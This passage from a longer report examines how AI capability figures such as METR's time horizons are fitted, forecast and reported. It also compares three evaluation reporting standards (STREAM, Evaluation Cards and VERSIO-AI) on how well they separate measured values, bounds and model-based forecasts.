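The published interval for Claude Mythos Preview lies entirely within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the two intervals alone don't show that Mythos Preview is more capable. Comparing the two systems task by task would be more informative, because much of the uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite affects both.

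The 16-hour limit applies to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite METR was using in May. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should move the limit, but a horizon from a new suite is also based on different tasks. A report that compares horizons from both suites needs to identify which suite each one came from.

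### The case for fitting a curve

Without a curve, an evaluator could estimate where success falls to 50% only from tasks close to that length, and a suite may have very few of them. A fitted curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks. This usually makes the estimate more precise, and it gives an estimate in cases where more flexible methods sometimes fail. When Barry added noise to the task lengths, his local regression sometimes failed to cross 50%, so it gave no 50% horizon.

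Results far from the value being read off a fitted curve can affect it even when they have little to do with it. For example, failures on one-minute tasks raised the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about three hours, though failing such a task shouldn't suggest that a system can handle longer projects. Analysts can reduce this problem by using a curve that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks, or by sharing the slope between systems.

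The choice of curve often affects the horizons more than it affects comparisons between systems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) analysed AI performance on a website's collection of mathematical programming problems. It compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as the time humans take increases. The two curves ranked the systems similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they also depend on the human baseline and the type of problem.

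The strongest reason to use a fitted curve is that analysts can test it on tasks it was not fitted to. In such tests, Barry's results favoured a shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian then improved on it with a shared spline. Publishing the results of these tests gives readers a reason to trust the curve within the range of the tasks tested, but not beyond it.

### What to print beside the value

The success rates behind a horizon are often easier to interpret than the horizon. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those estimated to take four to eight hours. Readers can see the improvement at both lengths without relying on a curve, although they still have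 to trust OpenAI's estimates of task length and success.

A report that gives a horizon should print:

- the equation, the fitted values of h and β, and the version of the method, since a correction can change the result without any new runs
- the observed success rate in each band of task lengths, with the number of tasks and families in the band
- the length of the longest task, the number of tasks near the horizon, and how many of those have measured human times
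- the sampling interval, with a note of what it leaves out, such as errors in task length and the choice of curve
- the range of values from other curves that predict held-out tasks about as well
- the value without any small group of tasks that changes it substantially
- a clear mark on any estimate or interval endpoint that lies beyond the tested range.

Most of this can go in a table or an appendix, but the main qualifications fit in one sentence. For Claude Opus 4.6, a report could say that METR's logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours on its software tasks, that other reasonable curves give roughly 8 to 12 hours, and that the 95% sampling interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, although no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

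## Reporting forecasts for untested systems and dates

Analysts use models fitted to results from tested systems to predict the scores of systems that nobody has run on a test suite, and to project trends to later dates. These predictions fill gaps left by slow testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

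Predicted scores for untested systems and projections for future dates are both model-based forecasts. Evaluators can check a predicted score as soon as they run the tests, but they have to wait until 2028 to check a projection for 2028.

### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

An analyst who has a new model's scores on public benchmarks can convert them into a predicted time horizon. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this in two steps. They first reduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one capability number per model, using the equation

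score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%, which is 50% when capability equals difficulty.

They then took the models for which METR had published horizons and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They used about 60% of these models to fit the line and the rest to check it. The result, in minutes, was

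time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85, so capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks had a lower R², with a median of 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warned that high correlations are easy to get with so few points. Their own line was probably fitted to only about 16 models. Judging from a footnote, about 26 models had both a capability score and a METR horizon, and roughly 10 of those were used for checking.

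Errors for individual models can be large even when R² is high. If horizons typically differ from their average by a factor of five, an R² of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of almost a factor of two. The formula gives 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 3 hours for GPT-5, while their horizons on METR's original suite were 56 minutes and 2 hours 18 minutes. The formula also magnifies small differences in capability, so a gap of about 0.2 units across the ten best models at the time becomes a twofold difference in predicted horizon.

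Epoch AI later repeated the exercise with its capabilities index. According to Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*, the R² rose to 0.92, and the index predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was about five hours, roughly twice the prediction. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the gap may arise because Claude models do better on coding, and worse on tasks with images, than their overall capability suggests. Ho and colleagues found signs of this pattern.

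*BRIDGE* (2026) uses a similar model in reverse. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI results and converts it into human completion time, so an analyst can put a new benchmark on METR's scale without timing anyone. It finds that horizons double about every six months. The conversion assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty stays flat between 2 and 30 minutes calls that assumption into question.

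### A forecast that changed when one model was added

In February 2026, a forecaster on an online forum tried to predict METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. The forecaster extended Epoch AI's index to newer tests, refitted it on ten benchmarks, and related the new scores to METR's time horizons for eight recent models. Followers on social media had guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

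The fit matched the followers' forecast for GPT-5.3-Codex but put Claude Opus 4.6 far higher, largely because of its score on one benchmark of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The two models had only one benchmark in common. Since companies choose which scores to publish, the forecaster distrusted the result and settled on about 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores. Adding these scores to the data made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro look harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although neither model had new results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an estimated time horizon of 11 hours. METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so the personal forecast and the followers' average were both too low.

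Anyone who publishes a forecast for an untested system or date can list the benchmarks behind each system's score and show how much the forecast changes when any one benchmark or model is left out.

### One horizon, three trends

An analyst could project the leading model's horizon to February 2027 by multiplying Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 by 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes.

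| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | about 3,600 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | about 570 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | about 160 hours |

The one-year projections range from just over one 40-hour week to just over five. All three fits predate METR's March 2026 correction, which shortened recent horizons, so a new fit would probably show slightly slower growth.

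The usual confidence interval doesn't cover the disagreement between the projections. METR's 95% interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives 58 to 128 hours after a year and excludes both of the other projections. The starting point is even less certain. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours becomes 37 to 457 hours after a year at the middle doubling time. The starting point would matter more than the choice of doubling time for about the first 19 months.

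The trend also depends on the task suite. On METR's original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which would give a forecast of about 122 hours instead of 209. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two doubling times describe slightly different quantities.

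An analyst needs a reason for choosing one window over another. One might start in 2024 because growth seems to have sped up around then. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast, but their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. Korenblit found a break in early 2024 in METR's data, although a line with a bend fitted only slightly better than a straight one. The argument against starting in 2024 is that the cause of the faster growth may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

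News reports often omit the period over which a trend was measured. Newsroom America wrote that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, but METR's headline finding was seven months.

### Stacking one model on another

Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend, a rise of 0.55 units a year, to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

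The ends of that interval match what their formula gives for capability growth of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, which are the ends of the 95% interval for the trend. The forecast interval therefore seems to allow for error in the trend but not in the conversion to hours, which is based on about 26 models. The match also requires counting a week as 168 hours, so a reader who assumed 40-hour working weeks would understate the forecast about fourfold. The central value is harder to reproduce, because growth of 0.55 units a year gives about 8 weeks, not the reported 17.

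Horizons of this length are also hard to define. Cotra points out that few tasks are intrinsically a year long, since people can usually split large projects into parts that take a few weeks. If AI agents can do the same, a system that handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability, and a straight-line projection would not predict that rise.

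### Curves that agree about the past

All three doubling times assume that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line. Moss dropped that assumption in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss gave each task its own difficulty and modeled each system's ability as one of four functions of its release date: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), an accelerating quadratic curve, a more flexible power law, or a curve that levels off at a ceiling.

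The four versions fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed much more. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. Each had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, of 0.067. Always predicting 50% would give a score of 0.25.

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
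|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | – |

The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could automate coding. The straight line and the quadratic curve give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Moss acknowledges that the uncertainty intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human completion times as exact.

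A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves with the older models included, and the scores then differed by at most about 3 points. METR reports that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. By "linear", METR means that the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year. That is not one of Moss's four curves, so the two findings don't conflict.

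METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has not slowed and small changes in the data would enormously change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but they are weak evidence that no ceiling exists, since a curve that levels off looks exponential until it starts to bend.

The original post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. METR's researchers disputed this, and Moss withdrew part of the argument. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute affects forecast dates less than the gap between the horizons suggests. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, the two definitions of an 80% horizon gave about 110 and 5 minutes in Moss's model. That is a difference of about 4.5 doublings, or 19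 months at the model's rate of one doubling every 4.3 months.

### Projection and prediction

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "prediction" for an estimate of how the climate will actually develop, and "projection" for a description of how it would respond to a stated scenario, such as a path of greenhouse gas emissions. A projection for high emissions is wrong if emissions follow the scenario and the climate responds differently, but not if governments cut emissions.

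The statement "If growth continues at its rate since 2023, the leading model will have an 83-hour horizon in February 2027" is a projection. Without the condition, it becomes a prediction, and whoever makes it must also judge how likely the growth is to continue.

The comparison with climate projections is limited because scientists can check emissions separately from temperature, whereas the condition "if the trend continues" nearly restates the forecast. A condition is more informative if it names a cause that people can observe independently, such as continued growth in spending on computing power.

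Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) give a well-labelled example of a forecast in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked experienced workers to judge AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks, and estimated that leading models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to above 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If that pace persists, they project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at a minimally sufficient standard. They list reasons progress might slow and call the projection an upper bound. However, the data don't rule out faster progress, so the projection is not a bound in the sense of an identified set. It also extends over a period more than three times as long as the one the data cover.

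In the same study, task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than in any of METR's three fits. But success on tasks of a given length rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The two figures are compatible because success falls very slowly with task length in this data, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at a given success rate. A doubling time from one set of tasks can therefore mislead readers about progress on another set if success falls with task length at a different rate.

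### How past forecasts turned out

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, forecast developments in 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exact for FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (1.1, against 1.13). They were too high for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%) and too low for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld (60%, against 72.6%) and the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62%, against 82%).

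Forecasts of effects outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The review also shows why a forecast needs a date and a rule for settling it. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and some respondents seem to have based their forecasts on older scores. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but nobody could score their answers because OpenAI removed the category.

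Trend projections have tended to be too low in recent years. Ho and colleagues deliberately picked an unfavourable cutoff date, September 2024, and found that a line fitted to data up to then would have slightly underestimated the following year, because reasoning models arrived just after the cutoff.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she changed her guess to more than 100 hours.

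*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a 40-hour time horizon, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's original forecast. GPT-6 Astra was released seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's three doubling times would have given horizons of about 62, 37 and 25 hours for a model released then. The 37-hour figure is closest, but the evidence is second-hand and METR had changed its task suite by then.

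Forecasts of the pace of AI progress have also missed. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

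Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart have been far too high. He compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI can handle are much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew more slowly between June and October. This is strong evidence against using METR's trend to forecast success at ordinary research work, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong for METR's own tasks, which are tidier and easier to score.

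### What a forecast needs to state

Readers can judge a forecast later only if its author recorded the assumptions at the time. The record for the 83-hour projection could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | 50% horizon of the leading public model in February 2027, on software tasks like those in Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Data window | Leading models released from 2023 to late 2025, before the March 2026 correction |
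| Model class | Straight line through the logarithm of the horizon, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 |
| Rival models | 43 hours with data since 2019 and 209 hours with data since 2024; other curve shapes not calculated |
| Condition | Horizons keep doubling every 130.8 days |
| Date of issue | March 2026 |
| Result that would count against it | A horizon below 43 or above 209 hours on a comparable suite |

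The last entry is difficult to apply because the suite behind this forecast can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A suite with longer tasks could measure an 83-hour horizon but would also change the quantity being forecast. METR dealt with this in January by comparing results for 14 models tested on both the old and new suites. A forecaster can specify in advance that a similar comparison will settle the question.

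A report can also forecast a success rate that evaluators can observe. If the leading model's curve has the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6's, horizons of 43, 83 and 209 hours imply success on about 65%, 73% and 82% of 16-hour tasks. With 31 independent tasks of that length, a measured rate of 73% would have a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 89%, which includes all three forecasts. Evaluators would need more long tasks than METR had in its January suite to distinguish even the highest projection from the lowest.

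## What existing reporting standards ask for

Measured values, bounds and forecasts all depend on details that a report may leave out. Reporting standards specify which details developers and researchers should publish. For each of three recent standards, we ask whether readers of a report that followed it in full could tell which values were measured, which were bounds, and which depended on a fitted model.

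### Three standards and their status

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Version 1 covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Tests of this kind feature in companies' safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The standard has 28 criteria, and reviewers grade each as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Several criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so all 28 would rarely apply to a single evaluation.

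McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies on their reporting standard. Five people then used a late draft to score two recent model reports, and this showed where the draft's wording was unclear. The scores cover only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can earn full marks if the report gives readers enough information to see its flaws.

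*EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist and a public platform. The checklist is based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and policy documents, including STREAM, two chapters of the EU code, and a 2025 report on capability assessment by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is much longer than STREAM and covers evaluations of every kind. It is also less settled, because the team is still using it to consult experts about what a consensus standard should contain. The platform gathers published results and shows readers which information is missing.

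The third standard, VERSIO-AI, is a 13-item checklist for academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor wrote it because they found that abstracts often turn results for one model into claims about AI in general. Version 1.2 is a candidate specification with a 60-day comment period. Gringras and Salahshoor list six papers that they judge to meet it within a limited scope.

Ghosh and colleagues compared their platform with 15 earlier efforts. They rated eight of these, including STREAM and Eval Factsheets (2025), as partial reporting frameworks, and only their own as a full one. The comparison is a useful overview of the field, but they chose the categories themselves.

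### Which system, and which tasks

VERSIO-AI is the most precise of the three about which system a result describes. Gringras and Salahshoor ask for the provider's exact model identifier, the access method, the evaluation dates, the reasoning mode and effort, the tools, the scaffold and the prompting strategy. Authors must also declare a "capability frame" by saying whether their claim concerns the most capable models, models in ordinary deployment or one tier of a product range. A paper that tested the small model GPT-5.4 mini would fail this item if it presented its results as evidence about the frontier, because it would be using a measured result for one system as an unlabelled forecast about others.

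Three of the 13 items form a core that journals could require before sending a paper to reviewers: the model version, the capability frame and, where relevant, the reasoning mode. However, Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the separate full specification has a different rule, which requires the model version and the evaluation date. A paper that gives an exact version but no date could pass the first rule and fail the second. The choice of rule would affect many papers, since fewer than a fifth of those Gringras and Salahshoor read in full gave a date.

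STREAM requires more detail about the tasks, including the number of test items, how evaluators chose any subset, and any changes to a published benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company converted a multiple-choice biology benchmark into open-ended questions. The converted test may well be more realistic, but its scores estimate a different quantity from scores on the original.

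One of STREAM's requirements can produce an unlabelled forecast. Evaluators sometimes test only an earlier version of the released model. To earn full marks, the report must then estimate how far the two versions differ in capability. McCaslin and colleagues note that no established method exists for this, and they accept a brief qualitative description. The estimate concerns a model that the evaluators did not test, but it appears among the test conditions, next to facts that they observed.

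A benchmark's name rarely identifies one set of questions, so Ghosh and colleagues' platform files each score under a path of up to five levels that shows which tasks it covers. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, reported by the company Artificial Analysis, is filed under a 500-question version of the benchmark, its advanced questions, and accuracy as the metric.

### Missing and disputed outcomes

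None of the three standards requires a range when some outcomes are unknown, but a report that complied with STREAM would often let readers calculate one. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers, three experts grade each response. If they disagree and can't reach consensus, the evaluators exclude the question, which removes 7% of responses. The model answer meets the standard because it discloses these exclusions, though it doesn't include a range. If a system averaged 50% on the other 93%, and every response had equal weight, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%.

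How evaluators treat disputed answers can decide what a report concludes. STREAM requires them to say which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score means the developer must test further. Suppose a model answers 112 of 200 questions correctly and 76 incorrectly, and the other 12 are in dispute. Dropping the disputed answers gives 59.6%, which is just low enough to rule the capability out. But the score could be anywhere from 56% to 62%, depending on how the disputes are resolved, so the test doesn't show whether the model is below the cut-off. Readers can notice this if the report gives both the cut-off and the number of disputed answers.

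Refusals raise the same difficulty. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may know the answer, and a user who gets past its safeguards could obtain it. If a model gives 60 correct answers and 25 wrong ones and refuses 15 questions, its score is 60% when refusals count as failures and 71% when evaluators leave them out. Without safeguards, it might score as high as 75%. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose how far refusals affected the results, for example by giving the number of refusals. The checklist by Ghosh and colleagues goes further and asks how the evaluators classified refusals, malformed outputs, partial answers and failures of the software that reads the answers. No item title in VERSIO-AI refers to missing or disputed outcomes.

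Errors by automated graders can also leave a success rate uncertain. When a language model does the grading, STREAM requires reports to state whether anyone checked it and to give a measure of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance. Suppose the grader passes 130 of 200 responses and disagrees with human experts on 20 of them. If it wrongly passed all 20, the true success rate is 55%. If it wrongly failed all 20, the true rate is 75%. Kappa is 0.79 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, so a reader who saw only kappa could not tell whether the grader was too lenient or too strict. Reports could show this with little extra work by publishing four counts: the responses that both the grader and the experts passed, those that both failed, those that only the grader passed, and those that only the experts passed.

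### What an interval covers

All three standards have an item about repeated runs. STREAM also requires an interval or another measure of uncertainty, with its confidence level, but lets evaluators decide which measure is appropriate. A report can therefore comply with STREAM without specifying whether its interval describes the questions in the test or the wider population of similar questions.

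This ambiguity affects one of STREAM's own model answers, in which a system averages 47.3% over ten runs of the full test, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. McCaslin and colleagues give a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same score. Dividing that by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, almost exactly the 5.2 in the example, so the interval seems to cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. For a test of 48 questions, the number in another model answer, the margin could be as large as 14 points when the score is generalized to similar questions.

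Ghosh and colleagues come closer to resolving this with a checklist in which they ask which sources of uncertainty an interval includes, which it leaves out and why. Jo and Wilson's proposed evaluation card would also require evaluators to say which sources of variation they averaged over. Either disclosure would let a reader tell the 5-point margin from the 14-point one.

Results under different test conditions can be mistaken for bounds. STREAM asks for such results partly because McCaslin and colleagues think they give clues to the upper and lower bounds of a model's performance. In their example table, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It reaches 63.7% when it also has more resources and the evaluators keep only the best of five responses. Each figure directly estimates a different quantity. The range from 47% to 64% is therefore not an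 identified set, because it does not bound a single success rate. A still better scaffold might also push the score above 64%.

### Values that depend on a fitted curve

STREAM covers benchmark scores, which rarely need a fitted curve, and has no criterion for choosing a statistical model. McCaslin and colleagues think other developers could extend it fairly easily to areas such as cybersecurity and AI research, where time horizons are common. A developer that used STREAM to report Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could meet the performance criteria by giving the horizon, its 95% interval and the number of runs, without telling readers that another reasonable curve gives about 8 hours.

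Under STREAM, evaluators should also flag any scoring detail that would not be obvious to readers and could meaningfully affect the results. The shape of the curve fits that description. But the examples given are unequal question weights and particular metrics, so a developer could easily overlook the curve, and reviewers might disagree about how to grade the omission.

One item in the longer checklist fits the problem better. In it, Ghosh and colleagues ask evaluators to state the assumptions behind an inference, including the form of the distribution and the independence of the observations, how they checked those assumptions, and how the interpretation would change if the assumptions were false. Elsewhere in the checklist, they ask for sensitivity analyses and for the point at which a test becomes too easy to measure further progress. For a time horizon, honest answers would include the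 values from alternative curves and the limit of the tested range.

Even so, a developer could put those answers in an appendix and print "12 hours" in the summary beside an ordinary success rate. Someone who read only the summary would see no sign that the two figures were of different kinds. The answers contain the information needed to classify each figure as a measured result, a bound or a forecast, but the standard doesn't require developers to do so.

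### Predictions and trends

Forecasts are the easiest values to recognise in a report that follows STREAM, because predictions about future performance have their own criterion in the section on interpreting results. Developers must say how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For models with openly available weights, which anyone can modify, they must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. Full marks require a brief explanation and a tentative prediction, either numerical or descriptive, of when the model family might reach an important risk threshold.

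McCaslin and colleagues give an example forecast of a 1.3-fold improvement within three to four months of release and a 1.5-fold improvement in the next model. The forecast is based on past trends and preliminary tests, but it includes no interval, no period for the past data and no rival trend, so nobody could reconstruct it or tell what would count against it. It is also unclear what "performance" means. If it means a benchmark score, a 1.5-fold improvement would raise 47% to about 71%, but it would raise 70% to an impossible 105%.

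STREAM requires developers to describe the evidence that would have changed their conclusions about risk, and to state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand. It doesn't ask for the same with predictions. In its example of a good answer, a developer has told the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the AI model outperforms the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

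In their item on trend claims, Ghosh and colleagues say that a report containing a trend or forecast should state "the relevant assumptions, uncertainty bounds, or falsification conditions". The "or" weakens the item, since an author might satisfy it with an interval alone. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 would then be enough, although it excludes METR's estimates from data since 2019 and since 2024.

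No item in VERSIO-AI explicitly mentions forecasts, but its last item, on whether a paper's conclusions match its evidence, could apply when a paper projects a result beyond the systems tested.

### The standards side by side

The table summarises the items that bear on the test.

| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards checklist | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured values | Number of items, scoring method, model version, interval, number of runs | Metrics, correctness rule, run settings, sources of uncertainty | Exact model version, dates, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, number of runs |
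| Missing or disputed outcomes | Effect of refusals, resolution of grader disagreements, checks on automated graders | Classification of refusals, malformed and partial answers; validation of graders | No item title refers to them |
| Dependence on a fitted model | No specific criterion | Statistical assumptions, checks on them, effect if they fail | No item title refers to it |
| Forecasts | Prediction for the next 3–6 months, with a brief explanation | Assumptions, uncertainty or falsification conditions | Only indirectly, through the match between conclusions and evidence |
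| Evidence of use | Five people scored two model reports with a draft | Platform covers 5,816 models; expert consultation on the checklist continues | Six papers judged to meet it within a limited scope |

None of the three standards fully ensures that a reader can tell measured results, bounds and forecasts apart. A report that completed the Evaluation Cards checklist would contain nearly everything a careful reader needs to do so. A report that followed STREAM would separate forecasts from test results and often disclose enough to work out bounds, but it could present a value from a fitted curve as a measurement. VERSIO-AI ties a result firmly to one system and configuration but includes little guidance on reporting how certain the result is.

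None of these standards calls for authors to label each number as a measurement, a bound or a value that depends on a model. None calls for the lowest and highest values that the unresolved outcomes allow, even where it requires the counts readers would need to calculate them.

### How much published results leave out

Most published results lack far more basic information, according to monitoring by Ghosh and colleagues on their platform. The monitoring covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results according to the abstract, or 101,955 according to the main text. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of these combinations, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from 93.9%. For benchmarks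 in which models act as agents, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the platform had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them.

These figures cover only what reached the platform, which collects results from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers. A setting that a developer disclosed in a long PDF may not appear there. The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the expected documentation, or three of 28 fields. Ghosh and colleagues could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks with the descriptive cards that supply many of those fields, so the low median partly reflects missing cards. They argue that any platform drawing on the same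 sources would find similar gaps. That seems right, but we don't know how much more a patient reader would find in the original documents.

Independent checks were rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

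This is weaker evidence of conflict than it appears, partly because the threshold ignores chance variation. On a 30-question test, two differing answers can produce a gap of 6.7 points. Most of the cases may also come from one benchmark. On the platform's page for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, 82 of the 172 models compared across sources have gaps above the threshold.

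Chance can't explain the largest gaps on that page. The open model QwQ-32B scored 76.4% according to Artificial Analysis and 70.4% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, but only 12.0% on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All three scores could be accurate for the different conditions under which the model was tested. Unless the test settings are reported, a reader who finds one of these scores can't tell which target quantity it estimates.

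Ghosh and colleagues did not record whether each value was measured, bounded or fitted, so their monitoring can't show how often reports confuse the three. It does suggest that many published scores lack a clear statement of what the number describes, which readers need before they can classify it.

### Why the requirements are short

McCaslin and colleagues kept STREAM's requirements short because developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from several teams. They did not want the standard to demand much more effort than a rigorous evaluation already takes. To check this, they wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also supplied a three-page template.

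STREAM lets developers withhold details that could help an attacker, provided that an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues also dropped items whose value to outside reviewers was unclear, and replaced vague questions with concrete ones that are harder to answer superficially. They also left things out so that different reviewers would give the same report similar grades.

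Ghosh and colleagues worry more that nobody will use a long form. They observe that checklists duplicate work evaluators have already done for other documents, and that few organisations have taken up this kind of documentation. Their platform therefore fills in what it can from existing sources and accepts incomplete records. It includes only the checklist items whose answers are likely to appear in published material, and it gives no grades. This makes the platform easy to adopt, but evaluators are less likely to answer the demanding questions about assumptions and forecasts because answers are optional.

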